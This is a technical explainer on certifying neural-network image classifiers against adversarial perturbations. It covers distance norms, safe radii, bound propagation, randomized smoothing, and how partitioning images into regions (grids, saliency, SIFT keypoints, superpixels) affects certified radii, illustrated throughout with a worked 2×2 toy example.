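# Dividing image inputs into regions when certifying the robustness of neural network classifiers

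## Safe radii, certificates and the ways to divide an input

Robustness certification means trying to prove that an image classifier will give the same answer when the image changes slightly. The classifiers are neural networks, functions built from layers of simple arithmetic whose weights come from training on labelled examples. They can be very accurate and still fail on an *adversarial example*, an image that the network misclassifies even though it is so close to a correctly classified one that a person may see no difference. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certification, trace the systematic study of such inputs to Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke a good number of them, but a sound proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

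Proofs of this kind require a lot of computation, and images have many pixels, so researchers often divide the input before certifying it. "Partitioning" can refer to several quite different operations, and the radii they produce do not always measure the same thing.

### Distances between images

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) represents an image as a vector of n numbers, each scaled between 0 and 1, where n is the width times the height times the number of colour channels. Each number is one dimension, so a 28×28 greyscale digit has 784 dimensions and a 32×32 colour photograph has 3,072.

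A 2×2 greyscale image, which has four dimensions, is enough to illustrate most of what follows. The top row has values 0.9 and 0.7 (pixels 1 and 2), and the bottom row has 0.2 and 0.4 (pixels 3 and 4). A toy classifier sums each row and labels the image "top-lit" if the top sum is larger and "bottom-lit" otherwise. The sums are 1.6 and 0.6, so the image is top-lit by a margin of 1.0.

Now suppose someone darkens pixel 1 by 0.3 and brightens pixel 4 by 0.4. The size of that change depends on the distance, or norm:

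- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a pixel in a colour image once under L0, even if all three of its channels change. They also note that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar images look to people.

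### The safe radius and its two bounds

The *safe radius* of an image is the distance to its nearest adversarial example under a stated norm. Wu and colleagues call it the maximum safe radius and define it for a chosen wrong class. They search only up to some distance d, and if no adversarial example lies within that distance, they record a value just above d.

In the toy case, the change above has L2 length 0.5 and doesn't flip the label, because the top row still has the larger sum, 1.3 to 1.0. Darkening both top pixels by 0.25 and brightening both bottom pixels by 0.25 has the same L2 length, but it makes both rows sum to 1.1 and flips the label. No smaller L2 change does this, so the L2 safe radius is 0.5. The L∞ safe radius is 0.25 and the L1 safe radius is 1.0. Under L0, the nearest adversarial example is two pixels away, because no single pixel can change by the full 1.0 needed to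 flip the label.

Nobody can find an input's safe radius by inspecting a trained network, so it has to be bounded from above and below. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.6 gives an *upper bound* of 0.6 on the safe radius. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better one might have succeeded. A proof that no adversarial example exists within 0.4 gives a *lower bound* of 0.4. A failed proof gives no bound either, unless the method also produces a counterexample.

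*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a strong attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The test network classified handwritten digits and was small enough for exact verification, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. A binary search started from the distance the attack had found. At each step an exact verifier either proved a smaller distance safe, which raised the lower bound, or returned a closer adversarial example, which lowered the upper bound. The search stopped when the bounds were within 0.001 of each other. Under L∞ it finished on 38 of 90 cases, where the attack's average distance was 0.042, close to the true average minimum of 0.038. In many individual cases, however, the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's distance, because the attack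 follows gradients and can settle in a local minimum.

Exact verification of this kind scales poorly. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in the worst case. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), also reports that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would certify. Practical certificates are therefore usually lower bounds, and how far they fall below the exact radius is unknown.

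A certificate guarantees only that the network's label stays the same within the certified radius, even if that label is wrong. The usual summary figure is therefore *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Lipschitz constants

The simplest certificate divides a margin by a rate. A *Lipschitz constant* L is a bound on how fast a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the winning class leads by some margin, and the scores can move only so fast, then the input has to travel a certain distance before the lead can vanish. For the L2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

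margin / (L√2).

The certificate includes the factor √2 because the leading score can fall while the competing score rises. For a general Lp norm the factor becomes 2^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the toy classifier the scores are the two row sums, L is √2, and the certificate is 1.0 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, which is exactly the safe radius. With a looser bound of L = 2, the certificate drops to about 0.35, although the safe radius is still 0.5.

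This is a serious problem for real networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a quick bound on L, but that bound is usually far too large. A large margin alone doesn't guarantee robustness either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, around one photograph. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

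Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because too small an L inflates the radius and makes the certificate false. One popular numerical routine approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early causes this error.

### Verifiers that propagate bounds

A *verifier* takes a network, an image and a distance and tries to prove that the label stays the same for every image within that distance. Under L∞, those images form a *box*, with one interval of allowed values for each dimension. If every pixel of the toy image may move by 0.2, the intervals are 0.7 to 1.0, 0.5 to 0.9, 0 to 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.6. The first interval stops at 1.0 because that is the brightest possible value.

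Interval bound propagation passes such intervals through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible output combines the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies the function to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, a positive lower bound on the winning class's margin proves that the label does not change anywhere in the box. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be loose.

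Interval bounds are loose because they don't record which quantities depend on the same pixels. Suppose a first layer computes the sum and the difference of pixels 1 and 2, and a second layer adds those results, which gives twice pixel 1. In the box above, the true output lies between 1.4 and 2.0. Intervals give 1.2 to 1.9 for the sum and −0.2 to 0.5 for the difference, and therefore 1.0 to 2.4 for the output. This range is too wide because it allows pixel 2 to have different values in the sum and the difference. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the bounds are useless.

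Linear bound propagation keeps some of that dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, an influential method of this type. A later variant, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes intervals as the fastest and loosest method, and α-CROWN as slower but the tightest of the incomplete methods it considers.

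When the bounds are still too loose, current verifiers split the problem and try again on the pieces, a procedure called branch-and-bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks first α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. In the competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown result earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

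### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing sidesteps the network's internals by certifying a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every dimension of the image. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f is most likely to give on the noisy image. If that class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, then g keeps its label within the L2 radius

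R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1. The proof shows that the most fragile base classifier consistent with pA and pB has a decision boundary that is a plane perpendicular to the perturbation. R is how far the noise distribution can shift before the top class is no longer this classifier's most likely output.

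The toy classifier already has a flat boundary. With σ = 0.5, the noise in its margin has standard deviation 1.0, so f returns top-lit with probability 0.841 and R = 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. This equals the true radius, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the true radius for every two-class linear classifier.

For a neural network, pA cannot be computed exactly, so the certificate is statistical. The standard procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to put a lower confidence limit on pA. It then sets pB to one minus that limit and abstains if the limit is not above one half. In most experiments, Cohen and colleagues allowed at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure would return a radius within which g was not robust. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if f gave the same answer everywhere, certifying a radius of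 4σ at that confidence would take roughly 100,000 samples.

The main advantage of smoothing is that it scales to large problems. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified an accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5 and, using more noise, 12% at radius 3.0. An L2 change of 1.0 is enough to take one pixel value from black to white, or to shift a hundred values by a tenth of the range.

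The radius is still a lower bound, now on the safe radius of g. The probabilities pA and pB alone cannot certify a larger L2 ball, but other facts about f might. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, show for uniform noise that the gap between the two radii grows where the decision boundary curves sharply and can become extreme in high dimension. On models trained with such noise, they found signs of a gap at nearly half of the correctly classified test images they examined.

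### What "partition" can mean

In the sense closest to the dictionary definition, a partition divides pixels into groups. Wu and colleagues require that the groups do not overlap and that together they cover every dimension. The toy image can be partitioned into its rows, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or its columns, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each group is a *region*, though the game-based papers call it a feature.

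Cutting the ranges of pixel values is a different operation, which divides the box but keeps the pixels together. In the bound-propagation example, the interval bounds on the output were 1.0 to 2.4 for the whole box. Cutting pixel 2's interval at 0.7 tightens them to 1.2 to 2.2 on each half. A verifier using these bounds cannot prove that the output exceeds 1.1 on the whole box, but it can prove this on both halves, which together contain every image in the box. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that works this way, VERAPAK. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, VERAPAK cuts each side of a box into four, and the resulting 16 boxes rebuild the original with nothing lost or duplicated. The paper calls each box a region, which can be confused with a group of pixels. Halving all four intervals of the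 toy image also makes 16 boxes, but doing the same for a 784-pixel digit would make 2^784, so some tools split elsewhere. PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, cuts input ranges on small problems, but on larger ReLU networks it branches on the neurons inside the network, which does not divide the input.

Overlapping pixel sets are used to prove L0 robustness, where an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount and the defender does not know which ones. For five pixels in a 28×28 image, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² possible choices. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the remedy with four pixels, which can be relabelled to fit the toy image. The sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} contain every possible pair, so if a verifier proves that arbitrary changes within each set leave the label unchanged, no two-pixel attack can succeed. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification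 via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) uses coverings in this way to turn L∞ proofs into an L0 guarantee. On the toy image the proof must fail, because darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 3 flips the label, and the first set contains both. The sets need to overlap because disjoint sets, such as the two rows, would miss that pair.

Finally, one can cut the picture into sub-images, classify each separately and combine the votes. Suppose the toy classifier judges each column by comparing its upper pixel with its lower one. The left column is top-lit by 0.7 and the right by 0.3, so both vote top-lit. If the final answer is top-lit only when both columns agree, the nearest adversarial example flips just the right column, at an L2 distance of 0.21. If one vote is enough, an attacker has to flip both columns, and the distance is 0.54. The safe radius differs from the original 0.5 in both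 cases because the voting system is a new classifier.

The word "segmentation" can also refer to a model's output. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) certifies models that label every pixel, which is a different task from segmenting an input to certify a classifier.

### Estimate, quantity or classifier

Interpreting a certified radius requires knowing whether the division changed the estimate, the quantity being estimated or the classifier. The kind of division does not determine which. An algorithm can use the rows of the toy image only to organise its search for adversarial examples. The quantity being estimated is then still 0.5, and only the bounds around it can differ. If the algorithm instead allows changes only in the top row, the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.71. This is a region-restricted radius, and an attacker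 who can also alter the bottom row needs a smaller change. The algorithm can also replace each pixel with the average of its group before classifying. Averaging within rows leaves both row sums unchanged, but averaging within columns sets all four pixels to 0.55, so the rows tie and the label of the original image changes to bottom-lit.

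## Deciding what to certify: the whole image or one region

Before dividing an image, one must decide which changes the certificate should cover. It can cover every change up to some size, anywhere in the image, or only changes to the pixels of one region while the rest stay fixed. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) expresses both as the same kind of query, which specifies the image, the set of dimensions that may change, the size of the permitted change, and the network. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is called the ordinary safe radius when the set contains every dimension, and the *region-restricted radius* when it contains only those of one region.

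For any network, norm or partition, the whole-image radius is at most the smallest region-restricted radius, because any change confined to one region is also a change to the image. In the toy image, the L2 radius restricted to either row is 0.71, so the whole-image L2 radius is at most 0.71.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the gap between certifying regions and certifying the whole image with a picture of a cat divided into sky, trees, cat and grass (their Example 1). They measure distance by the number of changed pixels. Flipping the label takes at least three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass, but only two if the attacker may choose them anywhere. Those two pixels must lie in different regions, since no single region has an adversarial example with fewer than three. One could therefore correctly prove, for each region separately, that changing two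 of its pixels is harmless, and the image would still have a two-pixel adversarial example.

### When an attacker can reach only one region

A whole-image certificate suits an attacker who can edit the image file or the camera's output. An attacker who can only change the physical scene has fewer options. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) points out that the usual norm-bounded attack alters the entire image, which would require physically altering everything in the camera's field of view. Placing a patch in the scene or a sticker on an object is much easier. For traffic signs, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) identifies printed stickers and whole-sign posters as the most widely used physical attacks, though it found only two earlier works that tried such attacks on commercial vehicles,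 each on a single model.

A region-restricted radius doesn't suit stickers well, because a sticker replaces pixel values instead of nudging them. For a sticker, it is more useful to check whether any values inside the region can flip the label. In the toy image, changing one pixel can't flip the label, but a sticker over the whole top row can.

The attacker also chooses where the sticker goes. The patch threat in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) allows arbitrary changes inside any one rectangle of a given size, so each position is a separate verification problem. A 5×5 patch has 576 possible positions in a 28×28 digit image. Certifying the regions of a partition one by one would miss patches that cross a border between regions. A physical sticker also doesn't stay on a fixed set of pixels. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, distance and lighting among the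 changes under which a printed patch must still work, and the first two also move the patch around the frame.

Some certificates cover every possible patch position. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies copies of the image with parts masked out, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images with two normally trained networks, because the networks misclassified the masked copies. Training them to handle masks raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. These guarantees are yes-or-no for a given patch size and do not include a radius.

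Region-restricted radii are also useful when there is no attacker. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis that extends the game-based work, Wu (2020) observes that human drivers ignore what surrounds a road sign, whereas some well-trained networks give background pixels more weight than the main object. Ideally, a network would recognise the sign even with a laughing emoji on it, let alone next to it. A small radius for the background is evidence that the network depends on the wrong part of the picture.

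### Why regional certificates do not combine

It would be convenient to certify ten regions separately and then merge the results into one whole-image radius. For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much smaller that radius would be.

Suppose the correct class leads one wrong class by a margin m, and that changing pixel j by one unit changes the margin by the weight wⱼ. Ignore the limits on pixel values for now. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the Lp distance to such a flat decision boundary as the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights:

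R = m / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If only region i can change, the weights for the other regions don't affect the result, so Rᵢ = m / ‖wᵢ‖q, where wᵢ contains only region i's weights. The relation between R and the Rᵢ depends on how the dual norms of the regions combine.

Under L∞, every pixel may move by the full radius at once, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The regional sums add up to the sum for the whole image, and dividing by the margin m gives 1/R = 1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + … + 1/Rₖ. Under L2, the squared weights add up, so 1/R² = 1/R₁² + 1/R₂² + … + 1/Rₖ². Under L1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. The attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the most influential pixel, which belongs to one of the regions, so R is the smallest regional radius.

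| Norm | Rule for a linear classifier | Toy image, by rows | Ten regions with radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1/R = sum of 1/Rᵢ | 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25 | 0.01 |
| L2 | 1/R² = sum of 1/Rᵢ² | 0.71 and 0.71 give 0.5 | about 0.032 |
| L1 | R = smallest Rᵢ | 1.0 and 1.0 give 1.0 | 0.1 |

Reading "every region is safe up to 0.1" as a statement about the whole image would overstate the image's L∞ radius tenfold. With several wrong classes, the L∞ and L2 rules can underestimate the image's radius, because the nearest wrong class may differ from region to region.

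The L2 figure agrees with a more general result. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studdid the smallest label-changing perturbation inside a randomly chosen subspace of the input. If the subspace has a tenth of the input's dimensions, that perturbation is about √10 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, and if it has a hundredth, about ten times as long. The result extends to curved boundaries as long as the curvature is small, and the estimates were very accurate for the trained networks tested in the paper. A block of pixels isn't a random subspace, though, and if the network relies heavily on the cat's face, the radius for the face will be smaller than this result predicts.

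All three rules in the table follow from the fact that the points on each side of a flat boundary form a convex set. Croce and Hein note that a linear classifier that is safe on two sets of inputs is therefore also safe on every mixture of them. For regions, this means that simultaneous changes of sizes r₁, …, rₖ are safe whenever r₁/R₁ + … + rₖ/Rₖ is less than 1. Ten regions can all change together safely if each changes by less than a tenth of its own allowance, which gives the 0.01 under L∞.

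The argument does not carry over to neural networks, because they are not linear. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove a similar result for attacks that mix scaled-down versions of two kinds of noise, but only for classifiers that are linear, at least throughout the relevant neighbourhood. They also construct a task where a non-linear model can resist each kind of noise separately but no model can resist the mixtures. Their networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, were about as robust to mixtures as to the separate kinds. The linear rules may therefore be a fair guess for some real networks, but this evidence comes from testing attacks and does not prove robustness.

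The guess can be badly wrong. Suppose the label of the toy image flips only if pixel 1 falls by more than 0.01 *and* pixel 3 rises by more than 0.01. A few ReLUs can compute this condition by taking the smaller of the fall and the rise. Changing only the top row or only the bottom row never flips the label, so both region-restricted radii are infinite. But the whole image has an L∞ radius of 0.01 and an L1 radius of 0.02, so even the L1 rule fails.

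Limits on pixel values can have the same effect on a linear classifier. If each pixel of the toy image is its own region, all four radii are infinite under the original row-sum classifier, because no pixel can change by 1.0 within those limits. The whole-image L∞ radius is still 0.25, which no formula can recover from the regional radii alone.

Certifying the regions jointly does work. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, give every input dimension its own allowance and prove that the label holds when all dimensions change at once. Under L∞, the certified set is a box with unequal sides, and their method uses linear bounds to search for the allowances that maximize its volume. In the toy image, one valid choice lets each top pixel move by 0.4 and each bottom pixel by anything under 0.1, because the margin then falls by less than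 0.8 + 0.2. No such statement follows from the separate row radii of 0.5 and 0.5 without also assuming linearity. Liu and colleagues found boxes of larger volume than the best uniform ones, particularly for networks trained to be robust. The drawback is that the verifier has to handle changes to all the pixels together, whereas a regional proof can hold most of them fixed.

### Feature robustness

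Wu and colleagues also define *feature robustness*, which depends on the whole partition. It is the value of a game in which one player picks a region, trying to keep adversarial examples far away, and the other changes pixels inside that region, trying to reach an adversarial example with as small a change as possible. As with the safe radius, the value is just above the search distance d if the second player cannot reach an adversarial example within that distance.

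Suppose an attacker has a budget b, no larger than d. If feature robustness is greater than d, at least one region has no adversarial example within the search distance, and confining all changes to that region keeps the image safe. If feature robustness is at most b, every region has an adversarial example within the budget, so confining changes to one region does not protect the image. If the budget is at least the safe radius but less than feature robustness, adversarial examples exist, but a defender who controls where changes may occur can exclude them. In Example 1, where the search distance is ten pixels, every region has an adversarial example within a budget of seven, but the grass has none within a budget of four.

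Which radius to certify depends on how much control the defender has over where an attacker can change pixels. Feature robustness in Example 1 is five pixels, but that is the radius of the strongest region, the grass, which an attacker is unlikely to choose. The relevant number is the smallest regional radius, three, if the attacker can pick any one region, and two if the attacker can change pixels anywhere. Wu uses the smallest radius in an example about an ink stain. If the cat is the weakest region and tolerates a small stain, the same stain is harmless in any other region. This reasoning only covers stains that lie entirely within one region, so a stain half on the cat and half on the grass needs a separate proof.

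Feature robustness is formally defined as the value of a recursive game. The first player picks a region, and the second moves to a new image that differs only in that region. The value is the distance moved plus the value of the same game restarted from the new image, and it is zero once the image is adversarial. If a single region covers the whole image, the first player has only one choice. The second player then moves directly to the nearest adversarial example, since by the triangle inequality a detour can't be shorter, so feature robustness equals the safe radius.

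Wu and colleagues separate this recursive contest from a simpler variant, used in their Example 1, which fixes one region from the start and looks for the region with the largest radius. Under the recursive definition as written, however, the two have the same value. The second player can always finish in one move equal in size to the radius of whichever region the first player has picked, so the value cannot exceed the largest regional radius. The first player can pick the region with the largest radius on every turn, and then the moves must add up to at least that radius.

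The extra turns do matter in the game that Wu and colleagues set up to compute the value. In that game, the second player changes pixels in small fixed steps, and the reward is the straight-line distance from the original image to the final one. The definition instead adds up the lengths of the moves. The thesis repeats both formulations unchanged.

In the top row of the toy image, lowering both pixels by 0.5 in steps of 0.1 takes ten single-pixel steps. Their L2 lengths add up to 1.0, but the final image is only 0.71 from the original in L2 distance. One large move, which the recursive definition allows, also has length 0.71. So the two formulations agree here, but only because each uses its own kind of move. Adding up the lengths of single-pixel steps would give the L1 distance whichever norm was chosen.

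The small-step game and the recursive definition don't always agree, because small steps let the first player switch regions halfway. For example, a network might flip the label when both pixels of one row have moved by at least 0.2 while the other row stays within 0.05 of its original values. Each row has an L∞ radius of 0.2, so the recursive definition gives 0.2. In the small-step game, the first player can pick the top row once, the bottom row once, and the top row from then on. A bottom pixel has then moved by 0.1 and the second player can never move it back, so the label never flips. Wu states a theorem equating the value of the game with a grid version of the recursive definition. If one takes the different moves literally, this network is a counterexample. The simpler variant avoids the problem, and the safest way to read a reported figure for feature robustness is as "the largest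 regional radius".

The whole-image safe radius does not depend on the partition. Merging two regions, however, gives a region whose radius is at most the smaller of the two original radii, since an attacker can now combine changes to both. In Example 1, merging the sky and the cat gives a radius of three pixels, or two if the two-pixel attack lies within the merged region. Merging regions can therefore lower the smallest regional radius and feature robustness but never raise them, and splitting regions has the opposite effect.

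Dividing the image into smaller regions can raise the reported feature robustness of the same network. For a linear classifier with equal weights and no limits on pixel values, splitting each of the ten regions in the table in half would raise every regional radius from 0.1 to 0.2 under L∞ and to 0.14 under L2, but leave it at 0.1 under L1. In the toy image, the L2 feature robustness is 0.5 with one region and 0.71 with two rows. With four single-pixel regions it exceeds any search distance, although an L2 change of 0.5 to the whole image still flips the label.

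## Dividing an image into regions

Anyone interpreting a regional radius needs to know which pixels the region contains and how the partition was chosen. In software, a partition is usually an array that gives each pixel an integer label for its region. For a colour image, labelling whole pixels keeps each pixel's red, green and blue values in the same region. The labels can instead apply to individual colour values, so a pixel's red value can be in one region and its blue value in another. This is mathematically valid, but such regions are hard to point to in the picture.

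### Uniform grids

The simplest partition cuts the image into square blocks and ignores what the picture shows. If the blocks are b pixels wide and rows and columns are numbered from zero, the pixel in row r and column c belongs to block row ⌊r/b⌋ and block column ⌊c/b⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. 7×7 blocks divide a 28×28 digit into 16 regions of 49 pixels each. If b doesn't divide the width, the blocks at the edge are smaller. For example, 5×5 blocks divide a 32×32 photograph into 36 regions of 25 pixels, 12 of 10 pixels and one of 4 pixels.

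A grid requires no access to the classifier and is the same for every image, but its borders cut through objects. If the lower-left block contains part of a cat and some grass, a radius certified for that block is correct for its pixels but doesn't show whether the classifier depends on the cat or the grass.

### Ranking dimensions by saliency

Saliency methods group pixels by how strongly they affect the classifier's output. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define a suitable score, which they call subspace sensitivity. Let c(x) be the network's confidence in the class it chose for the original image x₀. Pick some dimensions, and let X be the set of images obtained by giving those dimensions any allowed values and leaving the others alone. The score is the largest fall in confidence:

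S(X) = c(x₀) − (lowest value of c(x) for x in X).

To rank single dimensions, one computes this score for each dimension by trying evenly spaced values. Ten values for each pixel of a 28×28 digit make 7,840 images, which a graphics processor can classify in one batch. The true minimum may lie between two of the values tried, but a Lipschitz constant limits how much lower it can be. The procedure requires only the network's confidence scores, not its weights or gradients.

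For the toy image, the margin can serve as the confidence. Turning pixel 1 black lowers the margin by 0.9, and turning pixel 2 black lowers it by 0.7. Turning pixel 3 white lowers it by 0.8, and turning pixel 4 white lowers it by 0.6. Ranking the pixels from largest drop to smallest gives 1, 3, 2, 4, and splitting this list in half gives the regions {1, 3} and {2, 4}, which are the image's columns.

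Wu divides a 32×32 photograph of a ship into ten regions in this way, and the most influential ones roughly trace the ship's outline. However, the pixels in a region don't have to be connected, so two pixels in opposite corners can end up in the same region if their scores are similar.

Scores for single dimensions can also miss pixels that matter only in combination. In the earlier example of a network that changes its answer only if pixel 1 falls *and* pixel 3 rises, all four pixels score zero, so the ranking is arbitrary. Scoring pairs of pixels would detect this combination, but a 28×28 digit has 306,936 pairs, and testing ten values per pixel would require about 31 million images.

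Saliency partitions also make it harder to compare networks. If two networks each have their own saliency ranking, their regional radii refer to different sets of pixels, so one may score higher on feature robustness only because of its partition. Using the same partition for both is better.

### From SIFT keypoints to a Gaussian mixture

The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) is a computer vision algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image without a neural network. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) use SIFT to decide which pixels to alter without access to a network's internals. They consider it a reasonable proxy for what people notice in an image.

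SIFT works in four steps:

1. Blur the image by several different amounts. Light blurring removes only fine detail, and heavy blurring leaves only large shapes. Then halve the image's width and height and repeat.
2. Subtract neighbouring blurred copies from each other. Look for points that are higher or lower than all their neighbours, both in the same difference image and in those for slightly more and slightly less blur. These points are the *keypoints*.
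3. Calculate each keypoint's exact position in the original image.
4. Record its size, its response strength and a description of its surroundings.

Wicker and colleagues record each keypoint's coordinates x and y, size s and response r. They describe size as the magnitude of a gradient, and response as a measure of how well the point persists across scales. But in OpenCV, the library they used, size is a diameter that grows with the amount of blur at which the point appeared, and response is the point's contrast. Anyone reproducing the method should check which values their software returns.

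Keypoints are isolated points, so most pixels don't belong to one. To cover the whole image, Wicker and colleagues spread each keypoint out into a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill centred on the keypoint. For keypoint i and a pixel p at distance dᵢ from it, the height of the hill is

Gᵢ(p) = 1/(2πsᵢ²) × exp(−dᵢ²/(2sᵢ²)).

Each hill also has a weight φᵢ = rᵢ/(r₁ + … + rₖ), so that strong keypoints count for more. A Gaussian mixture adds the weighted hills:

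G(p) = φ₁G₁(p) + φ₂G₂(p) + … + φₖGₖ(p).

The paper's own formula multiplies the weighted terms instead of adding them. This is probably a misprint, because a product of Gaussians has the shape of a single Gaussian, with one peak however many keypoints there are. The paper also calls the size a variance, but the formula squares it, so it is a standard deviation.

The paper combines the horizontal parts across the keypoints separately from the vertical parts. Even with sums in place of products, this would create false peaks, because keypoints at (1, 1) and (9, 9) would also produce hills at (1, 9) and (9, 1). The formula above avoids this by multiplying the two parts for each keypoint before adding the results.

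The mixture is useful for sampling pixels at random, with a preference for the prominent parts of the image. Its components overlap, but this doesn't affect a search for adversarial examples, because any example found is valid however the search chose its pixels. A partition must assign each pixel to exactly one keypoint, and since every keypoint gives every pixel some weight, this requires another rule. A simple rule is to assign pixel p to the keypoint i with the largest weighted height, φᵢGᵢ(p).

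### Working from keypoints to a partition

Suppose an image is one pixel high and eight pixels wide, and a detector has returned two keypoints with equal response. Keypoint A is at pixel 4 and has size 1, and keypoint B is at pixel 7 and has size 3. Each has a weight φ of 0.5. The table gives the weighted heights, multiplied by 1,000.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
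| A | 0.9 | 10.8 | 48.3 | 79.6 | 48.3 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| B | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Region | B | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |

Region A is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and region B is {1, 7, 8}. This is a valid partition, but region B is in two pieces. Pixel 1 is closer to keypoint A, but it falls in region B because A's narrow hill has almost vanished there and B's wide hill has not. If the regions have to be connected, one can make pixel 1 its own region or move it to A. Either change gives a valid partition but can change the regional radii.

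Now suppose the detector also returned an exact copy of keypoint A. This can happen with SIFT, which may list one location several times with different orientations. The three weights are now one third each, and A and its copy tie at every pixel. If ties go to the keypoint listed first, the copy receives no pixels. This empty region has to be deleted because an attacker can't change anything in it, so its radius would be infinite and would make any network's feature robustness look perfect.

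Rounding can cause a less obvious error. For a keypoint of size 2 and a pixel 100 pixels away, the exponential in the formula is e^(−1250), which a computer stores as zero in ordinary double precision. In a large photograph, a pixel may be so far from every keypoint that all its heights become zero, and it goes to whichever keypoint is first in the list. Comparing logarithms avoids this. The pixel goes to the keypoint with the largest value of

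log φᵢ − 2 log sᵢ − dᵢ²/(2sᵢ²).

A plain or blurry image may have no keypoints, so the software needs a fallback, such as treating the whole image as one region.

### Superpixels

A superpixel is a connected group of pixels of similar colour or intensity, found by an algorithm that needs no labelled examples. Wu makes superpixels with k-means clustering, which starts with k centres, then repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its pixels.

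Clustering the toy image's pixels by brightness with k = 2 puts the centres at 0.8 and 0.3 and divides the image into its rows, whereas the saliency ranking divided it into its columns. The choice of method matters if the classifier will average the pixels in each region, because only averaging within rows preserves the toy image's label.

Clustering by colour alone would put a white cat and a white cloud in the same region. Superpixel algorithms therefore use position as well. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, Goli and Farnia (2024) average the pixels within each superpixel before classifying the image. They try the following three superpixel algorithms.

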